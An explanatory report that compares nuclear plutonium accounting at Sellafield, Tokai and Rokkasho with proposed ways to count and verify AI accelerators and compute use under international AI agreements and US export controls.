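In February 2005, BNFL reported 29.6 kg of plutonium as material unaccounted for (MUF) at Sellafield. It said this did not mean that any material had left the site. It also described the statistical controls at Sellafield's Thorp plant as the most advanced in the world, although a broken pipe there had been leaking heavily for a month.

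Defenders of safeguards reply that a discrepancy is not evidence of diversion. The European Commission made this distinction when it warned Sellafield about its accounting and gave it four months to act. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* quotes the Commission as saying it had not found that material "was actually lost or diverted from its intended purpose". The Japanese cases and the Thorp leak support them, because much of the plutonium turned out to be in gloveboxes, waste tanks and a sealed cell.

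However, the innocent explanation was only likely until staff cut open the gloveboxes or sampled the waste. The explanation for the 59 kg at Tokai is still mainly a judgment about the size of errors, since the powder from the recent flush-out probably accounts for very little of that amount.

The defenders also argue that accounting is one of several safeguards. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, calls it the fundamental measure and treats containment and surveillance as important complements. In 2003 the science ministry likewise cited cameras and seals, inspections, checks of the plant's design, and visits under the additional protocol as reasons to rule out diversion at Tokai.

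How much these other layers help depends on the material. At Thorp, a thief would have had to get intensely radioactive liquid out of a shielded cell that nobody enters, so the cell was strong evidence against theft. Mixed-oxide powder is much easier to handle, and people work beside it every day. The fabrication plant therefore depended more on its accounts, which were off by 69 kg.

Kikuchi, a former executive director of NMCC, also cites Thorp as practical evidence that accounting can detect a loss. Lyman agrees that the safeguards department noticed the problem when the safety instruments had failed. But 160–190 kg of plutonium had escaped by then, so the case is better evidence that accounting eventually finds large losses than that it finds 8 kg within a month. To catch thefts by insiders, Kikuchi recommends a faster system like near-real-time accountancy, with accounting areas smaller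 than those inspectors use today.

Lyman is right about speed, since none of these plants explained its discrepancy within a month of the first warning. But there is no sign that anyone stole plutonium from them, so the cases cannot show whether accounts, cameras and inspectors together would have caught a thief. For Rokkasho, Lyman noted that he had seen no report claiming the plant could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

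For 2003, the year of the 206 kg announcement, the IAEA found no indication that Japan had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. The *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019, updated 2021), from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, reports that the IAEA has repeated this conclusion in the years since. The conclusion covers the whole country and draws on all the information the IAEA has, so it is not a test of the accounts at any one plant. It also does not prove that nothing is missing, because a protracted loss below the detection threshold might leave no indication.

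Evidence from the last decade is thin because Tokai stopped reprocessing in 2007, Thorp stopped in 2018, and Rokkasho has not started commercial operation. Thorp still holds nuclear material, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspected its accounting in September 2024 and rated the management of staff competence green, according to ONR's *Sellafield* (2024). Staff competence was part of the problem at Thorp in 2005, but the plant's accountants no longer have to track plutonium through a running plant.

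## What would a running balance of accelerators count?

A data center operator could keep two running balances. One would track possession by counting the accelerators on the site. The other would track use in accelerator-hours (one accelerator available or working for one hour).

Possession calls for item accounting, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Accelerators are separate objects, and each can carry a serial number or a cryptographic identity. If the records are right and nothing is missing, the balance comes to exactly zero:

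Missing accelerators = opening count + received − sent out − scrapped − closing count

Use is closer to bulk accounting. The hours for which the accelerators were available should equal the hours the operator declares for particular work, plus idle time and time lost to faults:

Unexplained hours = hours available − hours of declared work − idle hours − lost hours

The operator has to measure or estimate several of these terms, so this balance will almost never come to zero.

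### One week's count

Take an invented site with 100,000 accelerators. This is a realistic size, since *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, reports that several AI companies are racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000. During the week the site receives 500 accelerators, returns 90 to the manufacturer for repair and scraps 6. It should then have:

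100,000 + 500 − 90 − 6 = 100,404

Staff find 100,401 accelerators, three fewer than the records show. That is 0.003% of the total, a discrepancy far too small to notice at a plutonium plant. For accelerators it needs an explanation, because a count has no measurement uncertainty (σMUF) that could account for it. Staff can recount in case they made a mistake.

A total can also hide discrepancies that cancel. When staff compare serial numbers, they might find that five listed units are missing and that two unlisted ones are in the racks, which gives the same difference of three. All seven could have innocent causes:

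- Technicians swapped two faulty boards for new ones and did not update the register. This explains two of the missing numbers and both unlisted ones.
- One unit is in a cabinet of spares that staff forgot to count.
- One was on a truck between two buildings at the cut-off time.
- One left for repair on Friday, but somebody entered the shipment on Monday.

Inspectors can check each of these explanations against a particular object or record. If the manufacturer never received the last unit, for example, that unit stays on the list as missing.

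The statistical tests for plutonium balances would add little to such a count, because they combine weak evidence from many balances, and a missing serial number is already strong evidence in the first week. Adding up the weekly differences, as CUMUF does, would only give the number of accelerators still missing. A test might help with monitoring late entries, though. If a site normally has three or four a week and the number rises to ten, either its records are getting worse or somebody is using late entries to explain missing accelerators.

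### How many accelerators go out for repair?

The 90 units sent for repair deserve more attention than the three missing ones, because units leave the site for repair every week with approval. Operators' published figures on hardware failures give a rough idea of this flow.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report interruptions at Meta on about 32,000 accelerators and estimate the rate for 100,000. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 accelerators and also cites Meta's experience with its Llama 3 model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites failure rates from IBM, and *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives a rate for a cluster of several thousand. Here are their figures scaled to 100,000 accelerators:

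| Source | Published figure | Weekly number at 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---:|
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | about 200 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | One failure every 18 minutes | 560 |
| Llama 3, cited by Lablup | 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators | about 330 |
| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days on 504 accelerators | about 430 |
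| IBM, cited by *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month | 460–1,150 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 0.1% a day, down from 2% | 700, down from 14,000 |

The first row assumes eight accelerators per server. The last two rows assume that the percentages refer to accelerators. If the percentages refer to servers, IBM's rate would mean about 60–140 faulty servers a week, and the improved BlueLM rate about 90.

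None of these figures is a replacement rate. In Meta's list, 214 of 678 interruptions came from accelerators, mostly from their memory. Applying that share to the two Meta rates in the table gives roughly 60–180 accelerator faults a week. Many of those would need no repair. Lablup identified ten of its 17 failures from error codes, and the listed remedy for each was a reset, a reboot or a restart of the job. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counts 112 errors on H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, and only 15 of those errors suggested that the memory had run out of spare rows.

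So 90 a week is plausible for a site of this size, though perhaps high for one that has been running for a while. If technicians ship whole servers, 90 accelerators would be only about 11 servers. The BlueLM figures also show that a cluster can fail 20 times as often when it is new as it does later. Inspectors therefore could not rely on a fixed "normal" repair rate to judge when an operator was sending away too many accelerators.

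The number of units away also depends on how long each one is gone. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where automation cut the average time to return a server to service from about 55 hours to 5, assuming that a replacement was available. The repairs themselves took longer and depended mainly on the outside company's schedule. If 90 units leave every week and each is away for six weeks, 540 are away at any time. These units resemble holdup at a plutonium plant because they belong in the accounts but nobody at the site can count them.

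*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to close this gap. Its draft treaty would treat broken accelerators as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. The 90 units in the example would then stay on the register under the repair company's name, and so would the 6 scrapped ones until someone had watched their destruction.

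### Balance areas in a data center

Like a reprocessing plant, a data center could have several balance areas:

| Area | What staff would record | Likely source of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | Serial numbers on arrival, compared with the manufacturer's shipping list | Unopened boxes, late entries |
| Store | New units and spares | Cabinets left out of the count |
| Racks | Serial number and position of each unit, its power use and running time | Board swaps |
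| Repair | Faulty units on the bench or with the manufacturer | Long waits, replacements with new numbers |
| Disposal | Destroyed units and their certificates | Units stripped for parts |

Staff would record each move twice, once when a unit leaves an area and again when it enters the next. If a unit leaves the racks on Tuesday evening and reaches the repair bench on Wednesday, a midnight count of both areas will miss it. The areas therefore need a common cut-off time, as at Tokai, and the balance needs an entry for units in transit.

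Accelerators arriving at a loading dock would be much easier to account for than spent fuel entering a reprocessing plant, because the manufacturer knows exactly which units it shipped. The shipper-receiver difference should therefore be zero.

A unit's presence in a rack is weak evidence that it is working. Lablup kept 3 of its 63 servers as spares. Operators also excluded some servers from large jobs for being slow or faulty, and three servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. An excluded server still counts as present in the possession balance, but its hours belong under idle or lost time in the use balance.

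### A week of accelerator-hours

With 168 hours in a week, 100,000 accelerators provide 16.8 million accelerator-hours. (This ignores the week's arrivals and departures. If the 500 new units started work halfway through the week, they would add 42,000 hours.) An operator might account for them like this:

| | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---:|
| Available | 16,800,000 |
| Declared training | 10,000,000 |
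| Declared running of finished models | 3,416,000 |
| Lost to faults and restarts | 2,500,000 |
| Idle spares | 800,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **84,000** |

The unexplained hours are 0.5% of the total, equal to 500 accelerators working continuously for a week. If the balance has an error of 1%, or 168,000 hours, which is a week's work for 1,000 accelerators, inspectors could not tell whether 500 accelerators had done secret work or the operator had measured something slightly wrong. They also could not detect the three missing accelerators, which would have provided only 504 hours.

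The operator has to measure idle and lost time separately. If it records whatever time is left over as idle or lost, the balance will always close and inspectors will learn nothing from it.

Lost time would be a good place to hide work because there is so much of it. In ordinary large-scale training, one fault stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 accelerators, a fault would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take 10 minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful training. Their new method lets most of the accelerators continue, which raises the share to 80%. The example uses that figure, so 2.5 million of the 12.5 million accelerator-hours set aside for training are lost. If the true loss were 2 million, the operator could still report 2.5 million and hide 500,000 accelerator-hours of work, equal to about 3,000 accelerators working all week.

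Some accelerators also keep running below their normal speed. One that runs at 70% is available for all 168 hours of a week but does only about 118 hours' worth of work. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large training jobs had such slow hardware and finished 35% late on average. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) likewise say that large cloud companies' capacity is less uniform than their marketing suggests. An hour of accelerator time is therefore a less uniform unit than a gram of plutonium.

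The statistical tests used on series of plutonium balances suit a balance of accelerator-hours much better than they suit an item count. CUMUF (cumulative material unaccounted for) would help detect a steady diversion of hours, and Page's test would help detect one that began at an unknown time. The covariances between balances would also be simpler. Unused hours cannot be stored for the following week, so there are no opening and closing inventories, and successive balances share only their systematic errors.

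This also means that shorter periods help less than they do with plutonium. A constant error of 1% equals 1,000 accelerators whether the period is a day or a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the threshold for one week is 3,290 accelerators working all week. Adding up 13 weekly balances would lower the threshold to about 910 accelerators working throughout if the errors were independent, but it would stay at 3,290 if the error were the same every week. As at a reprocessing plant, inspectors could then mistake a steady diversion that started in the first week for a badly calibrated meter.

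### Compute accounting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check called compute accounting. Inspectors would estimate the total computing a data center had done, then check that declared work accounted for nearly all of it. The proposal focuses on accelerators because they are specialized and physically large, whereas electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

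An agreement that only limited how many accelerators a state could own would need a possession balance and a search for hidden sites, but not this check.

The main difficulty is that an accelerator can do very different amounts of computing in an hour of running time. Depending on the work and the software, it performs anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is capable of. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this.

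In one, inspectors assume that the operator works efficiently. They count the hours for which accelerators were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers. They also verify how many operations the declared work required, and convert these into hours:

Hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Suppose the operator declares a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100 can perform at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at low precision. If inspectors assume 50% efficiency, which developers commonly reach in training, they would expect the training to take about 281,000 H100-hours. An operator that reached only 40% would have used 351,000 hours, leaving 70,000 unexplained even though it hid nothing. But if inspectors assume 40% and the operator reaches 50%, it can hide 70,000 hours of other work. Baker and colleagues would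 therefore set the assumed efficiency high and offer technical help to honest operators who fall short of it.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the accelerators use. They would have to allow for repeated calculations, since training software often recalculates a result instead of storing it. If they estimate 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the declared model needed 1.0 × 10²⁴, a 20% allowance for repetition would leave 0.1 × 10²⁴ unexplained. The energy needed per operation also varies with the type of work, the processor's speed and its temperature. Meta saw throughput change by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. At the example site, a change of that size would equal the work of 1,000–2,000 accelerators.

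The remaining method is to compare patterns of power use and data traffic. A given training job should produce a characteristic pattern, and inspectors would count only the hours that matched it. An operator might defeat this by finishing the declared work in fewer hours while imitating its normal pattern.

Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain and recommend checks of this kind mainly where a small undeclared share would not matter much. An error of 1% is probably optimistic. With the efficiency method, if inspectors assumed 50% efficiency when the operator had reached 45%, they would find 10% of the training hours unexplained. If the whole site were training, those hours would be equivalent to the use of 10,000 accelerators.

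*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same idea as a register of what each accelerator has done. The operator would try to show that too few unverified hours remained for a forbidden training run. Some hours could therefore go unaccounted for, and how many would be acceptable depends on what the agreement forbids.

### What would correspond to 8 kg in one month?

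Proposals for AI usually start from the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model, but nobody knows what that amount is. Scher and colleagues describe their limits as best guesses.

Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside declared facilities. They calculate that 16 H100s at 50% efficiency would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. These times serve the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion times for plutonium.

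Under the draft, states would update their registers of accelerators at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. The same assumptions show how many H100s could complete a banned run if they disappeared just after an update:

| Time until the next update | H100s needed for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---:|
| One week | 1,670 |
| 30 days | 390 |
| 90 days | 130 |
| One year | 32 |

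A 90-day interval would therefore be too long to give warning if 130 or more accelerators disappeared. The 540 away for repair in the earlier example could complete a banned run in about 22 days, if they worked. The draft also requires continuous verification at declared sites, so it does not depend on the register alone. Still, updating the register weekly would shorten the delay considerably and need no new measuring technique.

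The use balance could not enforce these limits. With an error of 1%, it might miss 1,000 accelerators, which could perform 6 × 10²³ operations in a week. That is 60% of the operations at which a run is banned, or enough for 60 separate runs at the level where monitoring begins.

A running balance better suits the much higher threshold in Baker and colleagues. They focus on work that takes thousands of accelerators several months, and suggest that a practical limit might even be in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose an operator secretly used 3,000 accelerators for 13 weeks at the example site. At a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have a 91% chance of detecting this if the constant error were 1%, but only a 9% chance if it were 10%.

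Any threshold would have to apply to a whole state as well as to each site. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. If 50 sites were each missing three H100s, those 150 chips would be enough for a banned run within 90 days.

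The threshold would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third every year. At that rate, a year from now 43 accelerators could do what takes 130 today. This is one reason their draft would restrict both accelerators and research on training methods.

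## How could inspectors check an accelerator balance, and what would it miss?

An operator that writes its own register can always make it balance, either by leaving a missing accelerator on the list or by never listing some of its accelerators. Inspectors would need evidence that the operator does not control, such as the manufacturer's records, responses from the devices and what they see on their own visits.

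No inspectorate keeps an accelerator balance yet. The closest practice is the enforcement of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China. To enforce them, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out where exported accelerators end up. Most of the evidence about these checks therefore comes from smuggling cases and proposals to stop smuggling.

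### Identities and shipping records

A secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy than a serial number printed on a label. Nvidia already fuses such keys into the H100 during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The device signs messages with its key, and a substitute without the key cannot produce a valid signature.

A common register is still a proposal. Manufacturers would enter every device, and later owners would record each sale, repair and scrapping. Ansari considers such a register achievable in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories made sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so only a few companies would have to make the first entries.

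With such a register, inspectors could get the list of a site's 500 new units directly from the seller and compare it with the operator's receipts, number by number. But accelerators often pass through several companies before anyone installs them. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data center to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

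The rack's identity was enough to trace it to its maker, but the maker's shipping record pointed to the wrong country. Gigabyte started its inquiry after the press reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Matching receipts with shipments might not have helped, because a dishonest buyer could have signed for the rack in Malaysia and sent it on.

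Other cases involve far more hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be about 7,300. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 130 accelerators could complete a banned training run in 90 days, so the servers would hold about 56 times that number.

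Nobody knows the total, but analysts have put it as high as 1.5 million Nvidia processors (Tom's Hardware, *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*). Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

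US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. The devices can help investigate a suspicious buyer, but a balance has to cover every accelerator.

### Asking each device to answer

Once an accelerator is running, a server can send it a random number, and the device signs the number with its key and returns it. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The response time also limits how far the device can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond.

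Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a device after 10 milliseconds. The signal has traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the device is within 1,500 km. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. But an answer after 40 milliseconds would prove little about where the device is, since a slow network could delay an answer even from the building next door.

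Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool that locates the company's chips to help detect smuggling. A system that covers all manufacturers and reports to inspectors has only been proposed. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared several ways of locating chips. It recommends locating them with timed requests and following up suspicious results with physical inspections.

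Ansari cites an estimate that the method would cost less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers around the world. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

The method's main shortcoming for a balance is that it locates devices only coarsely. Moving an accelerator to a data center 20 km away changes the travel time by only about 0.13 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. The answers could help show that 100,000 devices are in Malaysia, but not that they are all in one building.

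The method also requires devices to be switched on. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It would reveal just as little about spares and faulty units.

A determined owner might also extract a device's key and have another machine answer in its place. The H100's protections were meant for customers who share a cloud machine, and do not protect the chip from someone who can take it apart. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to repeat such an attack on thousands of chips, and worries more that one might insert a hidden weakness during production, which would affect every unit.

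Despite these limits, signed answers would give inspectors a count with a common cut-off time, which they never had at Tokai. All the working devices could answer within the same minute, so an operator could not show the same unit at two sites.

### Seals and cameras

A seal on a cabinet lets inspectors skip the units inside until someone opens it. At a reactor this can save a year of work, but technicians at a data center open cabinets often.

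At the site described earlier, 90 of 100,000 accelerators go out for repair each week. Racks of 72 would put them in about 1,390 racks. If faults were spread at random, repairs would open about 6% of the racks in a week and 57% within 13 weeks. If inspectors instead sealed each server of eight accelerators, they would need 12,500 seals, but repairs would break only about 9% of them within 13 weeks.

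Cameras are more useful at the loading dock and the store, where units enter and leave. Avellar warns that operators could stage a remote video inspection or use AI to generate the images. Inspectors would therefore want their own cameras that sign the images, like the protected instruments at Rokkasho.

Both techniques are routine in nuclear safeguards, but inspectors do not yet use them to keep an international count of accelerators. Some designers have proposed sealing the chip in an enclosure that erases the secret key if someone opens it. According to Ansari, the designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks such hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, which requires that tampering leave evidence but not that it be impossible.

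### How many accelerators would inspectors have to examine?

Inspectors can check a random sample by reading each unit's number and asking it for a signed answer on the spot. If a fraction *f* of the units is missing or substituted, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 1% and a 95% chance of finding at least one:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

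For a site with 100,000 accelerators, the numbers are:

| Missing or substituted | Share | Units to check for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 130 | 0.13% | about 2,300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 26,000 |

At five minutes per unit, 300 checks would take 25 hours and 3,000 would take 250 hours. The required sample size depends mostly on the share of accelerators missing, so a site with 10,000 accelerators would also need nearly 300 checks to reveal a 1% loss. Inspecting many small sites would therefore take much more work than inspecting one large site.

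The calculation assumes that inspectors choose units one by one. Checking four complete racks would cover nearly as many units with less walking. But if the operator had emptied 14 racks and listed them as full, four randomly chosen racks would include at least one of the 14 only about 4% of the time. If the test detects only half of the substitutes, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300.

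Inspectors can find units that are listed but absent by checking a sample from the operator's list. To find units that are present but unlisted, they have to start from the racks and look up each unit's number in the list.

Signed responses could make the sample much smaller. Suppose 99,000 devices respond and 1,000 don't. If 100 units are missing, all of them are probably among the 1,000 that didn't respond, and about 30 random checks in that group would find at least one missing unit with 95% probability. Inspectors would still need to check some of the devices that responded, in case another machine was responding for them.

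Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable today. Avellar calls it effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve it for risky exports. Inspection also depends on access. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Mollman reports that Huang told the Senate committee Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of its boxes.

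Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. One supplier's refusal to sell evidently did not stop deliveries through other companies. The US government has since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed (Haslam, 2026, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Huang said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips to China. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors, but it can prepare for an announced audit much more easily than for a surprise visit.

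### Would US law require these checks?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported accelerators to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. According to the post, the Commerce Department would choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including timed requests to the chip and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law.

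Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an operator could move evidence before the auditors came. Experience at Tokai supports this, since inspectors there switched from monthly visits on known dates to random visits with about two hours' notice. Companies' own statements would also count as a mechanism, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce accepted only those, the United States would get operators' declarations with no independent check.

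The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators had not yet settled the final text.

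The act, if Congress passes it, would cover only accelerators that leave the United States. It would be a useful trial of the methods, but an international balance would also have to include American data centers.

### Rules from the plutonium plants

At Rokkasho, the operator must declare its figures before it sees the inspectors' results. An accelerator operator should likewise hand over its full register before it learns which units inspectors will examine or what is on the seller's list. Otherwise it could record exactly the missing units as "away for repair". The rule would protect the signed answers less well, because the operator knows from its own software which devices are switched off.

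Inspectors would also depend on shared instruments, especially for the balance of accelerator-hours. The H100 already has counters that record operations and power use. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for oversight because they were designed for debugging and are exposed to the chip's internal software. Like the shared gauges at Rokkasho, the counters would need authentication before inspectors could rely on them.

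CSET adds that an independent organization should own the servers sending the requests, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Such a body could extend the record in cases like Gigabyte's, where the maker's record ended with a shipment to Malaysia.

Rokkasho's operator and inspectors paid heavily for protections they added late. A new data center could be built with places for inspectors' cameras, cabinets that take seals, and labels that staff can read without pulling out a server. Changing the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

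The cost of inspection is already a problem for export controls. The US administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar expects the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets that money. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work. They would need protection from commercial pressure, since an auditor chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason not to report problems.

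Lyman's objection that Rokkasho's safeguards depend on a cooperative operator also applies here. Inspectors need the operator to unlock the cabinets and keep the devices connected. If the operator refuses, as Megaspeed seemed to with some of its boxes, inspectors can treat the refusal as a warning, but they still won't have a count.

### Secrecy and security

Even operators who comply with every rule have reasons to resist inspection. A register reveals how much computing power a company has, where it is and how fast it is growing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that users of AI chips may fear spies and saboteurs among the inspectors.

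Baker replies that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, would keep hardware inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

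These replies work well for a count of accelerators, because an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing a company's models or data, and the random number that a device signs is unrelated to its work. The replies are weaker for a balance of use, which requires evidence about the work itself. Baker's optimism about such a balance depends on inspection methods that protect private data, and much of that technology is still under development.

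Operators and importing countries also worry about who could control their chips. Some proposals would let an authority slow down or disable a chip remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject this because a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would hold that power. For an accelerator balance, inspectors only need chips to respond. Keeping this function separate from remote control would remove one of the strongest objections and give an intruder less to gain from breaking into the system.

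But states would still have to trust the manufacturer that puts the keys into the chips. China would have little reason to accept a register that relied entirely on an American company.

### How far do researchers trust the nuclear comparison?

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The tool closest to an accelerator register is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemizes all its material. The AI version would list a data center's chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

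Krawec rates this as having low feasibility for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists. A list of accelerators alone would be shorter and reveal less than the one Krawec describes. The most feasible tool in the study is a public database of news, company announcements, shipping information and other open sources. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

Baker is more hopeful about the politics. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later expanded to every nuclear facility in a state. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can expand quickly. One important difference he sees is that states treated AI security as a fairly low priority in 2023 and were less willing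 to pay for verification.

Ansari compares chip registers to nuclear material accountancy but finds the comparison weak in several places. Detectors at a border can find nuclear material by its radiation, but accelerators emit none. The nuclear system took decades to build, and AI is advancing too fast for a chip register to take that long. A trained model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied.

The lack of radiation from accelerators matters mostly for detecting smuggled ones. At a declared site, an accelerator is easier to identify than a tank of plutonium nitrate because its chip can produce a cryptographic signature.

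### What a correct balance leaves open

A state may have accelerators that it never declared, even if every listed one is in its place. The IAEA had this problem when it concentrated on declared facilities. Baker writes that the agency repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system.

Inspectors could look for undeclared accelerators with a worldwide balance. If manufacturers had made 5 million units, and all the registers and destruction certificates covered 4.95 million, 50,000 would be missing. Inspectors would not know where to look for them, and the method would work only if every manufacturer reported honestly. Power use and heat can help reveal a large secret data center, but they would be less useful for finding 130 accelerators, which would fit into 17 ordinary servers.

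Someone far away can also use accelerators that are where they should be. Scott told the Senate hearing of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting such capacity (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

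Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* uses this to argue against location tracking in general. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. The point is correct, but it is a reason to check customers as well as count chips. Cloud companies could verify who their customers are, although a customer could split its work among several companies.

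An operator might also do forbidden work on its own declared machines. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless jobs, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

Compute accounting is meant to fill this gap, but large errors are likely. Signed reports from the chips might eventually reduce these errors. But large training runs use thousands of chips, and according to the research Ansari reviewed, protected computing on the H100 did not yet work across many chips at once.

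Finally, the same number of accelerators can produce more capable models as methods improve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such improvements, together with smuggling, have already made chips a weaker point of control. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a particular purpose. Ansari reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For a model that took 10²⁴ operations, that is less than 10²², the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. Sixteen H100s could do it in about a week without being removed from their racks.
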